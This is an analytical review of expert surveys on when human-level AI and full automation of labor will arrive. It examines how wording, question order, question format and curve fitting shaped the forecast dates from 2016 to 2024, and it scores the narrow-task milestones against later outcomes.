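The respondent counts are for each survey as a whole. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation.

The gap in years between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has almost halved since 2022, but the ratio between the two waits has risen in every round. Respondents in 2016 expected to wait nearly three times as long for full automation as for HLMI, and those in 2024 expected to wait about four times as long. The gap has shrunk as both dates have moved closer to the present, but the forecasts have not converged in relative terms.

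A change of definition does not explain these movements. The 2023 questionnaire uses the 2016 definition of HLMI, with the same exclusion and the same instruction about feasibility. The final sentence on full automation is also identical in the reports on the two rounds. AI Impacts describes the 2022 and 2023 questions as mostly identical. Portfolio gives the 2024 HLMI milestone as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

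The organizers widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the new and old venues held similar opinions. The fall in both dates between 2022 and 2023 was also statistically significant among people who answered the fixed-probability questions.

Published dates for the same round still differ by a year or two. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, which was the organizers' original figure before small code changes and better data cleaning moved it to 2060. Something similar may have happened to full automation in the 2016 round, which is 122 years away (2138) in the original paper, 120 years away in its abstract, and dated 2136 in the 2025 journal article. The larger differences come from method, which is why *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 rather than 2061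 for HLMI in the 2016 round. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and then combining the curves both require judgment.

Those judgments matter much more for full automation than for HLMI. In the 2016 survey's fixed-years form, the median respondent gave full automation a 0.01 percent chance within 20 years and a 3 percent chance within 50. Respondents gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, so the 50 percent year depends on how the curve is extended. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50 percent after about 105 years. If the 20-year answer were 0.13 percent instead, the curve would be flatter and reach 50 percent after about 160 years. That small change moves the date by more than 50 years, though respondents can hardly be expected to distinguish 0.01 percent from 0.13 percent.

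The published dates are consistent with this. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50 percent year for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the one for full automation moved at least 26 years later. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50 percent year for full automation moved about twenty years earlier, but its 10 percent year hardly changed, from 2036 to 2037. Respondents' answers determine the early part of the curve fairly well, but the middle depends largely on the fitting method, so a change of twenty or thirty years in the full automation date may not reflect a change of opinion.

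### Explanations for the gap

In both versions of their report on the 2023 survey, the organizers write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." Portfolio reports that they were still unsure after the 2024 round, but thought the different definitions and ways of asking might contribute.

The organizers put the HLMI and full automation questions to different people, so the two dates do not show that any one expert expects a long gap between the milestones. Treated as a single forecast, the dates are very strange. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, thezvi asked whether the experts really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations, during two of which the machines would also be doing the AI research. Because the organizers assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held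 much the same opinions, and the difference between the dates must come from how the organizers asked.

The occupations group answered five questions about particular jobs before the general one, and the fifth asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their answers to that question may have determined their answers to the next. In 2016 the median waits were 50, 100 and 200 years for the last occupation, and 50, 90 and 200 for full automation. Similar answers make sense, because all occupations are automatable only when the hardest one is. Nobody asked the HLMI group to name the hardest task, and its members may have estimated dates for something closer to a typical one. If so, the order of the questions produced the gap between the two groups' forecasts, by leading the occupations group to take "all" occupations more seriously than the HLMI group took "every" task.

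However, the order of the questions cannot explain the answers about AI researchers. The three jobs that came before had median waits of 10, 30 and 13.5 years. If respondents had anchored on those numbers, they would have given an early date for AI researchers, but they gave one later than their date for HLMI.

A better explanation for that answer is that people expect more difficulty when they picture a job they know in detail. Every respondent was an AI researcher and could think of many parts of the work that no machine could do. In 2023 the organizers sorted the occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last, using the categories of O\*NET, an American database of occupations. The most common categories were:

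- computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers);
- life, physical and social science (77);
- healthcare practitioners and technical occupations (56);
- management (49);
- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

The first category includes AI research. Respondents may think highly of their own profession, or the preceding question about AI researchers may have influenced them. Either way, many were thinking of work that demands a great deal of knowledge and judgment. "Every task" includes the same work but doesn't bring it to mind.

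These answers also count against the organizers' suggestion that respondents think of physical work only when asked about occupations. If robots were the main reason for the late dates, one would expect builders, plumbers and cleaners near the top of the list, but healthcare is the only one of the first three categories in which many people work with their hands. Respondents also dated AI research later than HLMI, though it needs hardly any manual skill. Physical work may add to the gap, but it can't be the whole cause.

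The HLMI group may also have read "task" narrowly, to mean the sort of problem on which researchers test their programs. The evidence is indirect and comes from a third forecast, which the organizers obtained by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance at its tasks the field had covered in that time. If someone has worked for ten years and thinks the field covered 40 percent of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 15 years at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation, so respondents who dated HLMI may have been imagining steady progress on research problems. The match could also be a coincidence, since reaching human level in one research area is a much smaller achievement than doing every task. The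 survey's own list of narrow tasks can't have suggested this reading, at least in 2016, because the organizers asked about those tasks after HLMI.

Confusion between feasibility and adoption was probably a minor factor. Some respondents may have estimated when people would no longer work, because the phrase "full automation of labor" suggests that reading and the instruction to ignore adoption came several questions earlier. The organizers raised this possibility based on their experience testing the questions. But in 2016 the median respondent gave truck drivers a 50 percent chance of being automatable within ten years, and a respondent thinking about adoption would have allowed more time for haulage companies to replace their trucks and for governments to change traffic law. The dates also do not jump between the last occupation and full automation, where the misleading name first appears.

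The missing assumption about disruption explains at most a small part of the gap. Suppose the two groups differed only in that assumption, and that full automation is at least as likely as HLMI if science continues undisturbed. Without disruption, the 2016 chance of full automation within twenty years would then be at least 10 percent. For the overall chance to be only 0.01 percent, respondents would have had to be at least 99.9 percent sure of a major disruption in that time. The estimates for the longest spans, 30 percent for HLMI within 40 years and 3 percent for full automation within 50, would imply at least a 90 percent chance of disruption. Medians from different people do not combine exactly in this way, but the conclusion is safe because hardly anyone is that pessimistic.

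In the journal article, the organizers again listed question order and the missing assumption as possible causes, and added that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they logically are. They left out the preprint's conjectures about physical manipulation and adoption. On the evidence above, question order and attention to particular hard jobs are the most likely causes. Their effects are difficult to separate because everyone who received the general question was asked about particular jobs first.

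### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

As in 2016, the fixed-years form produced later dates than the fixed-probability form in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the HLMI group put a 50 percent chance 17 years away in the fixed-probability form and 34 years away in the fixed-years form.

AI Impacts found the same pattern for occupations, as had earlier trials with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The effect is larger for distant events. For truck drivers in 2016, both groups gave a 50 percent chance within ten years, but one gave a 90 percent chance within twenty years and the other gave 75 percent. For the job of AI researcher, the fixed-probability group gave a 50 percent chance within 50 years, while the fixed-years group gave only 10 percent.

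The organizers ran a regression on the 2016 answers that controlled for region, seniority, gender and citations. People who received the fixed-probability form predicted waits about 30 percent shorter than other respondents did, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The effect of having studied in North America rather than Asia was much larger and clearly significant.

Question format cannot explain the gap between HLMI and full automation, because the organizers asked both questions in both formats and found a gap each time. It does add to the uncertainty about either date. Psychologists had documented the effect of format before 2016, but there was no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the organizers weighted the two equally. They do not propose a cause for the effect. One plausible contributor is that the fixed-probability question assumes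 the event will eventually become 90 percent likely, whereas someone who doubts this can write small percentages in the fixed-years form.

### What a single "expert date" leaves out

A journalist who wanted to know when the researchers of 2023 thought there was an even chance of human-level AI could have quoted any of four years:

- 2040, for every task, from the fixed-probability answers;
- 2047, for every task, from both formats combined;
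- 2057, for every task, from the fixed-years answers;
- 2116, for every occupation, from both formats combined.

The organizers lead with 2047, and most coverage follows them. VentureBeat's headline reported a 50 percent chance of AI beating humans at all tasks within twenty years, and the article mentioned full automation further down. The size of the reported change in opinion also depends on the question. When AI Impacts announced that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades" since 2022, the lower end came from HLMI (13 years) and the upper end from full automation (48 years).

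The choice of question is a particular problem for anyone interested in employment. A labor ministry would naturally turn to the question about occupations and conclude that it had most of a century to prepare. If it read only the HLMI answers from the same survey, it would conclude that machines able to do all of its citizens' work more cheaply could exist within a generation, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

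A respondent who noticed the conflict could bring full automation forward, push HLMI back, or do both, and the choice can't be decided by logic alone. In the journal article, the organizers compare their results with other judgment-based forecasts, including those of the forecasting platform Metaculus (2039 in 2023, and 2031 by 2025) and the forecasting group Samotsvety (2043). The HLMI dates are similar to these, while the full automation dates are much later. That is a modest reason to trust the HLMI dates more, but the other forecasters were also answering general questions about AI and may have overlooked the same hard jobs. One reason to trust the full automation dates is that the occupations group had thought about specific work for longer before answering, although the curve fitted to its answers is unreliable so far into the future.

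According to Portfolio, the organizers think the survey's pool of experts in 2024 probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

Comparisons over time are safer than any single year, as long as they use the same question. The 50 percent year for HLMI fell from 2061 to 2042 in eight years under an unchanged definition. This 19-year drop is a real shift in respondents' answers, though it is only about a third of the gap between the two milestones in the latest round.

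## The task milestones asked alongside the general definition

If the respondents are right, no one will be able to check the forecasts for HLMI or full automation of labor for many years. The 2016 organizers also asked about 32 much narrower tasks, from beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds to proving new theorems. In the aggregate forecast, 20 of the 32 had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Each respondent gave forecasts for four randomly chosen tasks, so only 24 to 52 people answered about each one.

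Like the AGI-09 tests, the list is a task-list criterion, but the organizers did not treat any of the tasks as a sign of human-level AI. They wrote their questions after interviewing machine learning researchers, and many of the tasks come from the research of the time. For example, notes beside the tasks mention a program that had learned Atari games through hundreds of hours of play and another that could join single large LEGO bricks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites the AGI-09 survey but does not connect it with the 32 tasks, so the evidence supports only a resemblance between the tasks and the AGI-09 tests.

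### A different human for each task

The general definition compares machines with "human workers", but the organizers set a separate standard for each narrow task. The last column of the table shows 2016 plus the number of years until the aggregate forecast gives a 50 percent chance that machines will meet the standard.

| Task | What the machine must do | Comparator | 50 percent year |
|---|---|---|---|
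| Translation | Translate most types of text in most popular languages | An amateur, fluent in both languages but "unskilled at translation" | 2024 |
| Transcription | Write down speech in varied accents and a noisy place | A typical human | 2024 |
| Laundry | Fold it equally well and equally fast | The median clothing store employee | 2022 |
| Putnam competition | Do as well in a very hard mathematics contest | The best human entrants | 2050 |
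| Theorems | Routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems that top journals would publish | None named, but in effect professional mathematicians | 2059 |
| LEGO | Assemble any set from its pieces and instructions, using non-specialized robot hardware | None | 2024 |
| Simple Python code | Write concise, efficient, readable code for algorithms such as quicksort, a method of sorting lists | None | 2024 |

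The laundry wording is the most precise of these. The machine must match the median person who does the work for pay, in both speed and quality. If the 2012 definition of HLMI had used a similar comparison, respondents would not have had to wonder whether a "typical human" could perform surgery.

In two of the other tasks, as in Turing's imitation game, a judge decides whether the machine has passed, so the result depends on who is judging. In one, the machine reads a text aloud so well that an expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's. In the other, it produces a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

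None of the 32 tasks includes a cost requirement. A robot that folded shirts as well and as fast as a shop assistant would meet the milestone even if each shirt cost $50 to fold.

### What "feasible" means

The organizers counted any task on the list as "feasible" if at least one of the labs with the most resources could get a machine to do it in under a year. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to.

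This is looser than the feasibility clause in the definition of HLMI, because the HLMI question is still about "HLMI existing", while for the narrow tasks the machine need not exist. For example, if in 2020 a leading lab could have built a laundry-folding robot in ten months but preferred to work on language models, folding laundry would count as feasible in 2020, even if nobody built the robot until 2030.

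The definition of feasibility specifies who must be able to build the system and how long they may take, which the definition of HLMI leaves open. But it makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, while the lack of one may mean only that no lab was interested. The aggregate forecast for Angry Birds was 2019, but if no lab had tried the game by then, no one could have told whether the forecast was correct.

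### The list in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the organizers reran the 2016 survey with almost all of its questions unchanged, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They kept all 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including any they thought machines could already do. The only visible edits are in the background notes. In 2016 one note said that some Atari games "have posed problems" for a well-known program, and by 2023 it said that they "initially posed problems". Respondents in 2023 still read, in a note from 2016, that image-recognition networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples.

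The organizers added seven tasks in 2023, after testing new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others:

- build a website that can take payments;
- fine-tune an existing open-source language model, which means training it further so that it does better on a chosen test;
- find and fix a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users;
- replicate a published machine learning study;
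- carry out a new machine learning study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept;
- install the electrical wiring in a new house;
- solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

All seven wordings rule out further human input, much as "unaided" does in the definition of HLMI. In the original list, only the theorem task requires the machine to work "autonomously". The new tasks are closer to paid work, whereas several of the old ones are games. The two tasks on machine learning studies, like the theorem task, use professional standards as the test, so a judge can ask what a conference would accept without choosing a typical researcher.

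Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 percent year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier. The surveys were more than a year apart, so the expected wait fell by about two years. In the fixed-probability answers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a statistically significant change for only seven of the 32 tasks, all toward earlier dates. The largest of these changes, about six years, was for writing a best-selling novel or story. In the aggregate forecast, that task moved about nine years earlier, according to a post by AI Impacts that DailyAI reproduces. The estimates for laundry, LEGO and publishable theorems hardly changed.

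The same paper reports that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. The 2016 survey asked about 32 tasks, but the comparison probably covers only the 18 plotted in the 2016 paper's main chart.

Part of this apparent growth in pessimism comes from the method. The organizers fit each person's answers with a gamma curve that starts on the day of the survey, so the aggregate 50 percent year always falls after that day, even for a task that every respondent thinks a machine can already do. The 2016 forecasts for four of the 18 tasks (Angry Birds, poker, laundry and the strategy game StarCraft) were 2022 or earlier, so they had to move later by October 2023 whatever the respondents believed.

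The forecast for the Putnam competition, by contrast, moved at least 16 years earlier. In 2016 respondents gave the task an even chance of being feasible by 2050. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and the Putnam was not one of the six.

### Scoring the forecasts

The 2016 forecasts have a good reputation. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who answered the survey. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) is the most systematic test of the forecasts. Levermore checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could build the system within a year, so he compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years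 with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that machines had achieved 10 of the tasks and said the true number was probably between 7 and 15. He estimated that the experts' median answers implied about nine.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, because the experts could get the total right while expecting the wrong tasks. The score is the average, across tasks, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. When he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

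The evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. Giving every task a 31 percent probability, the share that Levermore judged met, would have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. The score is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. It would have risen from 0.19 to 0.25 if every forecast had been 20 percent later, mostly because of rounding. For five tasks, the median wait for a 50 percent chance was 5 or 5.5 years, just inside his limit. Making those waits 20 percent longer puts them outside it, and his method then treats the forecasts as 10 percent instead of 50.

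Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, he counted the Python task as met, but not the laundry or LEGO tasks. The result for robotics is probably sound, since several companies would have liked to sell a machine that folds laundry. The result for games is less certain, because labs may have stopped working on them.

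### Three tasks that machines have done, or nearly done

The wording of the Python task leaves it unclear whether language models have met it. Levermore counted the task as met by February 2023, which would make the aggregate forecast of 2024 at least a year too late. By then anyone could ask ChatGPT for a quicksort program and run the result. But under the task's wording, the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists going through quicksort, and a language model has also read many quicksort programs during its training. If "given only" covers training, the model has not met the milestone, because it did not have to work out the algorithm from the examples. The organizers explicitly limited training in the Go task, where the machine may play only as many games as the best human players have, which suggests they did not intend a limit here.

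The essay task was harder to judge. The machine must write a high-school history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", and the aggregate forecast was 2026. Levermore did not count it as met in February 2023. A reader who commented on his post gave ChatGPT the survey's own example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a friend who teaches history marked the essay 5 out of 9, a comfortable pass that few people would call a high grade. Today's models would probably get one. The plagiarism requirement has become less clear since 2016, when plagiarism detectors looked for passages copied from other texts and an original essay by a machine would pass. Schools now also use programs that try to recognize machine-written text. If those count as plagiarism detectors, the task depends partly on whether they can recognize the machine's text, which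 has little to do with writing history essays.

The Putnam milestone is fairly easy to judge because the contest's organizers publish the human competitors' scores. The 2016 survey's forecast of 2050 already looked far too late in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result did not meet the milestone, because the Olympiad is a different contest, for school pupils, and a silver medal is below the best human entrants. But it showed that a machine could already solve very hard problems with known answers, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since. The conditions are still open to dispute, because the wording does not specify whether the machine must keep to the contest's time limit or whether people may first translate the problems into a formal language.

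The theorem task, forecast for 2059, may well cause the longest dispute over whether it has been achieved. Even if a company released hundreds of machine-written proofs, a judge would still have to decide whether the results were good enough for top journals, whether the machine had chosen the theorems itself, and how many successes count as "routine". Refereeing can take years, so that decision could come long after the machine had done the work.

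### What the tasks can tell us about the general forecasts

The organizers hoped that the near-term milestones would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". But each person forecast only four tasks, so an individual's good record could be luck. The milestones are more useful for judging groups, particularly for comparing the two question formats.

The earliest date in the fixed-years questions, ten years after the survey, passed in mid-2026. In the medians that AI Impacts published, the fixed-years group gave 16 of the 32 tasks an even chance or better within ten years, and the fixed-probability group gave 28 tasks those odds. Adding up the probabilities, the fixed-years group expected about 13 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026. The fixed-probability group expected at least about 18, since it gave 90 percent or more to nine tasks and 50 percent or more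 to another 19. A careful count of the tasks that were feasible by then could show which format produced better forecasts, which the organizers could not tell when they decided to weight the two equally. The count would be best left until mid-2027, because a system that a lab starts in June 2026 and finishes eleven months later was feasible in June 2026.

Such a count would be less informative about HLMI. Levermore warns that forecasters who are accurate over a few years may not be accurate over a few decades. The milestones also don't test generality, since 32 separate programs could meet all 32 of them without any one program being able to run a hotel or look after a patient. No task on the list requires a machine to manage people. AI Impacts similarly points out that the task the 2016 paper labels "math research" would be easier than the occupation of math researcher, so the paper's chart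 doesn't show that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics.

People can also change their minds about whether a task is a step toward human-level AI. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes how, when a machine passes a test of intelligence, some people decide that the test did not require intelligence after all, and others complain about moving goalposts. Fixed wording prevents anyone from changing the test afterward, but it does not prevent this reinterpretation.

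The respondents do not seem to have considered tasks like these when they estimated a date for HLMI. In the fixed-probability answers of 2016, the median time to a 50 percent chance was 50 years for publishable theorems and 40 years for HLMI. Mathematicians are paid to prove theorems, so the answers about mathematics contradict the general forecast in the same way as the answers about AI researchers. If machines prove publishable theorems decades earlier than the experts expected, we still will not know how far to move the date for HLMI.

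## Three surveys of 2017–2019 that chose other wordings

The 2016 organizers removed the vague word "most" from the Oxford definition by requiring machines to do every task, but three surveys over the next three years did not use that requirement. In 2017 Toby Walsh kept "most". In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues asked about several percentages of the tasks people do for pay. In 2019 a team that included two of the 2016 organizers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, set a single threshold of 90 percent.

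### 2017: "most" again, after a list of 70 jobs

Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's dates depended on whom they had asked. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he points out that 64 percent of the delegates at a conference on artificial general intelligence had replied, compared with 31 percent of everyone invited. Researchers trying to build general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it soon, so he conjectured that other experts would be more cautious. To test this with the same milestone, he kept the 2012 wording about most professions and a typical human.

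Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, had tried to test a similar idea in March 2016 by asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when superintelligence would arrive. He defined superintelligence in the words Bostrom had used in 1998. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose "never". Walsh thought the question too ambiguous and the options too coarse for a useful comparison with Müller and Bostrom's results.

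Walsh collected 849 responses between January 20 and February 5, 2017:

- 200 AI experts, who had written papers for the AAAI conference of 2015 or for IJCAI, another broad AI conference, in 2011;
- 101 robotics experts, who were fellows of a professional robotics society or authors at a leading robotics conference;
- 548 non-experts, who had read an article on the news site The Conversation about a poker program that had beaten top players.

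The table sets their median dates beside those of two earlier groups who answered in the same fixed-probability form.

| Group | Wording | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's AI experts | 2012 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh's robotics experts | 2012 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh's non-experts | 2012 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors | 2012 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
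| Machine learning researchers of 2016 | 2016 | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |

The experts predicted later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, as Walsh had expected. The non-experts' 50 percent date was within a year of 2040, the combined 50 percent date in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

The exact years are uncertain because respondents had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh interpolated between the two dates on either side of the median. The 2061 median therefore shows only that fewer than half of the AI experts chose 2050 or earlier and that at least half chose 2075 or earlier. The two 90 percent medians for experts are even less certain because they fall after the last date on the form. They depend on the year Walsh assigned to "after 2100", which he does not give.

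Before the question about HLMI, respondents classified 70 occupations by whether they were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Walsh took the list from a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at risk. A small group of economists and machine learning researchers had labeled the 70 occupations by hand, marking 37 as at risk, and Frey and Osborne had trained their program on them. The median non-expert in Walsh's survey also marked 37, the median AI expert 33 and the median robotics expert 29. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the widest disagreements. For example, 33 percent of non-experts thought electrical engineers were at risk, compared with 6 percent of experts, and for economists the figures were 39 and 12 percent.

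These answers are a rare clue to what people understood by "most". A majority of the 70 occupations is 36. The median non-expert marked more than that, and the non-experts' 50 percent year for HLMI was 2039, just after the two decades ended in 2037. The median AI expert marked only three occupations too few for a majority, yet the AI experts' 50 percent year was 2061. They may have taken "most" to mean far more than half, or they may have thought that a job could be at risk before a machine could do it as well as a person. The 70 occupations are also not a random sample, because the people who labeled them had picked ones they felt confident about. Walsh considered the two sets of answers consistent because people who expected HLMI later also marked fewer occupations, but that doesn't explain the 24 years between 2037 and 2061.

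### Did the stricter wording of 2016 matter?

The 2016 definition produced a slightly earlier date than Walsh's survey did, 2057 by the organizers' own count. If that definition is harder to satisfy than the 2012 one, its date should have been later.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the 2012 definition less demanding, yet it also calls Walsh's question "almost identical" to its own and takes the similar dates as a sign that experts outside machine learning hold similar views. If the stricter wording added ten years, Walsh's AI experts would have dated the 2016 milestone to about 2071, 14 years later than the machine learning researchers did, and the two groups would disagree. If the two groups do agree, the stricter wording added almost nothing. These figures can support agreement between the groups or an effect of the wording, but not both.

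We can't tell from the figures which is right, because the two surveys differed in more than their wording. Walsh's experts came from broader fields, and some had qualified through a conference held six years earlier. He also does not report where they had studied, and the 2016 forecasts differed by decades between regions. A moderately different mix of countries could therefore hide a ten-year effect of wording or produce a gap that looks like one.

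The order of the questions could also have hidden the effect of the easier definition. Walsh's respondents had just thought about 70 particular jobs, which may have made them more cautious. In the 2016 survey, people who had considered particular jobs gave much later dates than the rest.

The effect of the wording is smaller than the differences between surveys that used the same wording. At all three probabilities, the estimates of Walsh's AI experts were closer to those of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016, who answered a stricter question, than to those of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who answered the same question as Walsh's experts.

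### 2018: five milestones instead of one

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, replaced the single milestone with five. They defined "transformative AI" as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. One very general system could do this, but so could a large collection of narrow ones, which would not qualify under a literal reading of the 2012 definition. They also thought earlier surveys were limited by asking respondents to date a remote event. Major advances along the way could change society and the pace of later research, so they thought forecasts of nearer and more comprehensible scenarios were necessary.

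They left "transformative AI" and every term associated with artificial general intelligence out of the questionnaire. They do not explain why, but Müller and Bostrom, whom they cite, had avoided such terms for fear of bias.

The questions were about "human tasks", which Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined as all unique tasks that humans are "currently paid to do". This is very close to Nilsson's phrase about tasks that humans perform for pay, but they do not cite him, so they may not have taken it from him. They distinguished tasks from jobs, noting that AI that could do half of a lawyer's tasks might still not replace the lawyer. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI systems, taken together, to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of human tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". They also estimated when a single "broadly capable" system could do 90 or 99 percent. Gruetzemacher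 and colleagues did not ask about 50 percent for a single system because they could not envision a broadly capable one that could do only half of human tasks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached attendees at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 people completed the survey. Of these, 119 attended ICML or IJCAI in Stockholm and 45 attended a conference on human-level AI in Prague. The table shows the median wait in years from 2018. The last column counts people whose answer was more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never".

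| Milestone | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of tasks, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 5 |
| 90 percent of tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 90 percent of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 8 |
| 99 percent of tasks, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| 99 percent of tasks, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

For many systems working together, the 50 percent years are 2028 for half of all tasks, 2043 for 90 percent and 2068 for 99 percent. More than twice as many people thought the 99 percent milestone impossible as thought the 90 percent one impossible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those people out of the calculations, so the 99 percent medians are probably a little early. When a survey uses a vague word for coverage, respondents have to choose a percentage themselves, and near the top a small difference in interpretation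 can shift the date by decades.

The date for 99 percent of tasks is later than the date the 2016 respondents gave for "every task", although "every" is stricter and the 2016 definition also required the machines to be cheaper. People who had just given dates for 50 and 90 percent probably paid more attention to the difficult remaining tasks than people who read the word "every" once.

Walsh's experts dated "most professions" to 2061, about 18 years later than this group dated 90 percent of tasks. Counting professions instead of tasks could explain much of the gap. If machines could do nine of the ten tasks in each of ten professions, they could do 90 percent of the tasks but none of the professions in full. A percentage therefore makes "most" clearer only if the question also specifies what to count.

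Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not give respondents a list of tasks. In an extra question, they asked what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do already. The median answer was 21.5 percent, rising to 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten, but individual answers covered the whole possible range. Answering for the present requires no prediction, so part of the disagreement about the future must be disagreement about how to count tasks or what "feasible" means.

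People from the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates than the other respondents, with less uncertainty. They predicted waits about half as long for the four milestones at 90 percent and above, assuming the statistical model uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Since they made up more than a quarter of the sample, the combined medians are probably earlier than those mainstream researchers alone would have given.

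The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), renames the subject and summarizes the milestone loosely. Its highlights mention a 10 percent chance this decade of systems that "outperform" humans at 90 percent of tasks, but the questionnaire required only that a machine equal a typical human. The abstract gives 15 years as the median wait for a 10 percent chance of 99 percent of tasks, while the earlier paper gave 25 years for many systems and 30 for one. The earlier paper did give 15 years for one system doing 90 percent of tasks, so the new figure may come from the wrong column or from a fresh analysis.

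### 2019: more than 90 percent of a published list

The 2019 organizers also asked about a share of paid tasks, but they specified which tasks counted. In the questionnaire printed in *Forecasting AI Progress*, "human-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines can "collectively" do more than 90 percent of the tasks that matter to the economy, meaning those in O\*NET, the American database of occupations. Machines must do each one "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". Respondents could leave out any task "legally or culturally restricted to humans", such as jury service.

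The organizers cite the 2018 survey as similar but do not say they took the 90 percent threshold from it. They probably did, because the two teams knew each other's work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thank Baobao Zhang for comments on their study, and Zhang's team thanks Gruetzemacher for feedback on theirs.

The new definition settles several questions that earlier ones left open. A machine has to outperform the typical surgeon, but not the best one. The standard is fixed at 2019, so it doesn't rise if surgeons later improve with new tools, and the tasks stay on the list even if some of the jobs disappear. The word "collectively" allows many specialized machines to meet the milestone together.

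The exclusion is broader than in 2016. Respondents in 2019 could ignore jury service altogether, whereas in 2016 a machine still had to weigh evidence as well as a juror does. The word "culturally" probably also excludes priests, if their congregations want them to be human.

The organizers dropped the cost clause, the word "unaided", and the instruction to think about feasibility. In the printed wording for new respondents, they also left out the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

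The definition still does not say whether all tasks count equally. If the list had 1,000 tasks, machines that failed at 99 of them would meet the definition, even if those 99 took up half of everyone's working hours. The paper's abstract is also much less precise. It describes the milestone as "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently", which would include unpaid tasks and leaves out the median worker.

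The organizers contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and used forecasts from 289 of them for this question. The aggregate forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2034, a 50 percent chance by 2060 and a 90 percent chance by 2107. The 2016 answers, analyzed in the same way, gave 2032, 2058 and 2106. The 50 percent date was 41 years away in the 2019 survey and 42 years away in the 2016 survey, so the looser definition had no visible effect, though opinion may have become more cautious over the same period and hidden one.

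The only evidence that the field had become more cautious is that people who answered the old definition twice gave later dates the second time. This evidence is less convincing when the two question formats are separated. Among the 27 people who got the fixed-probability form, the median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved a few years earlier. The later dates came from the 22 who got the fixed-years form, whose median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 percent. Twenty-two people are too few to show a change across the whole field.

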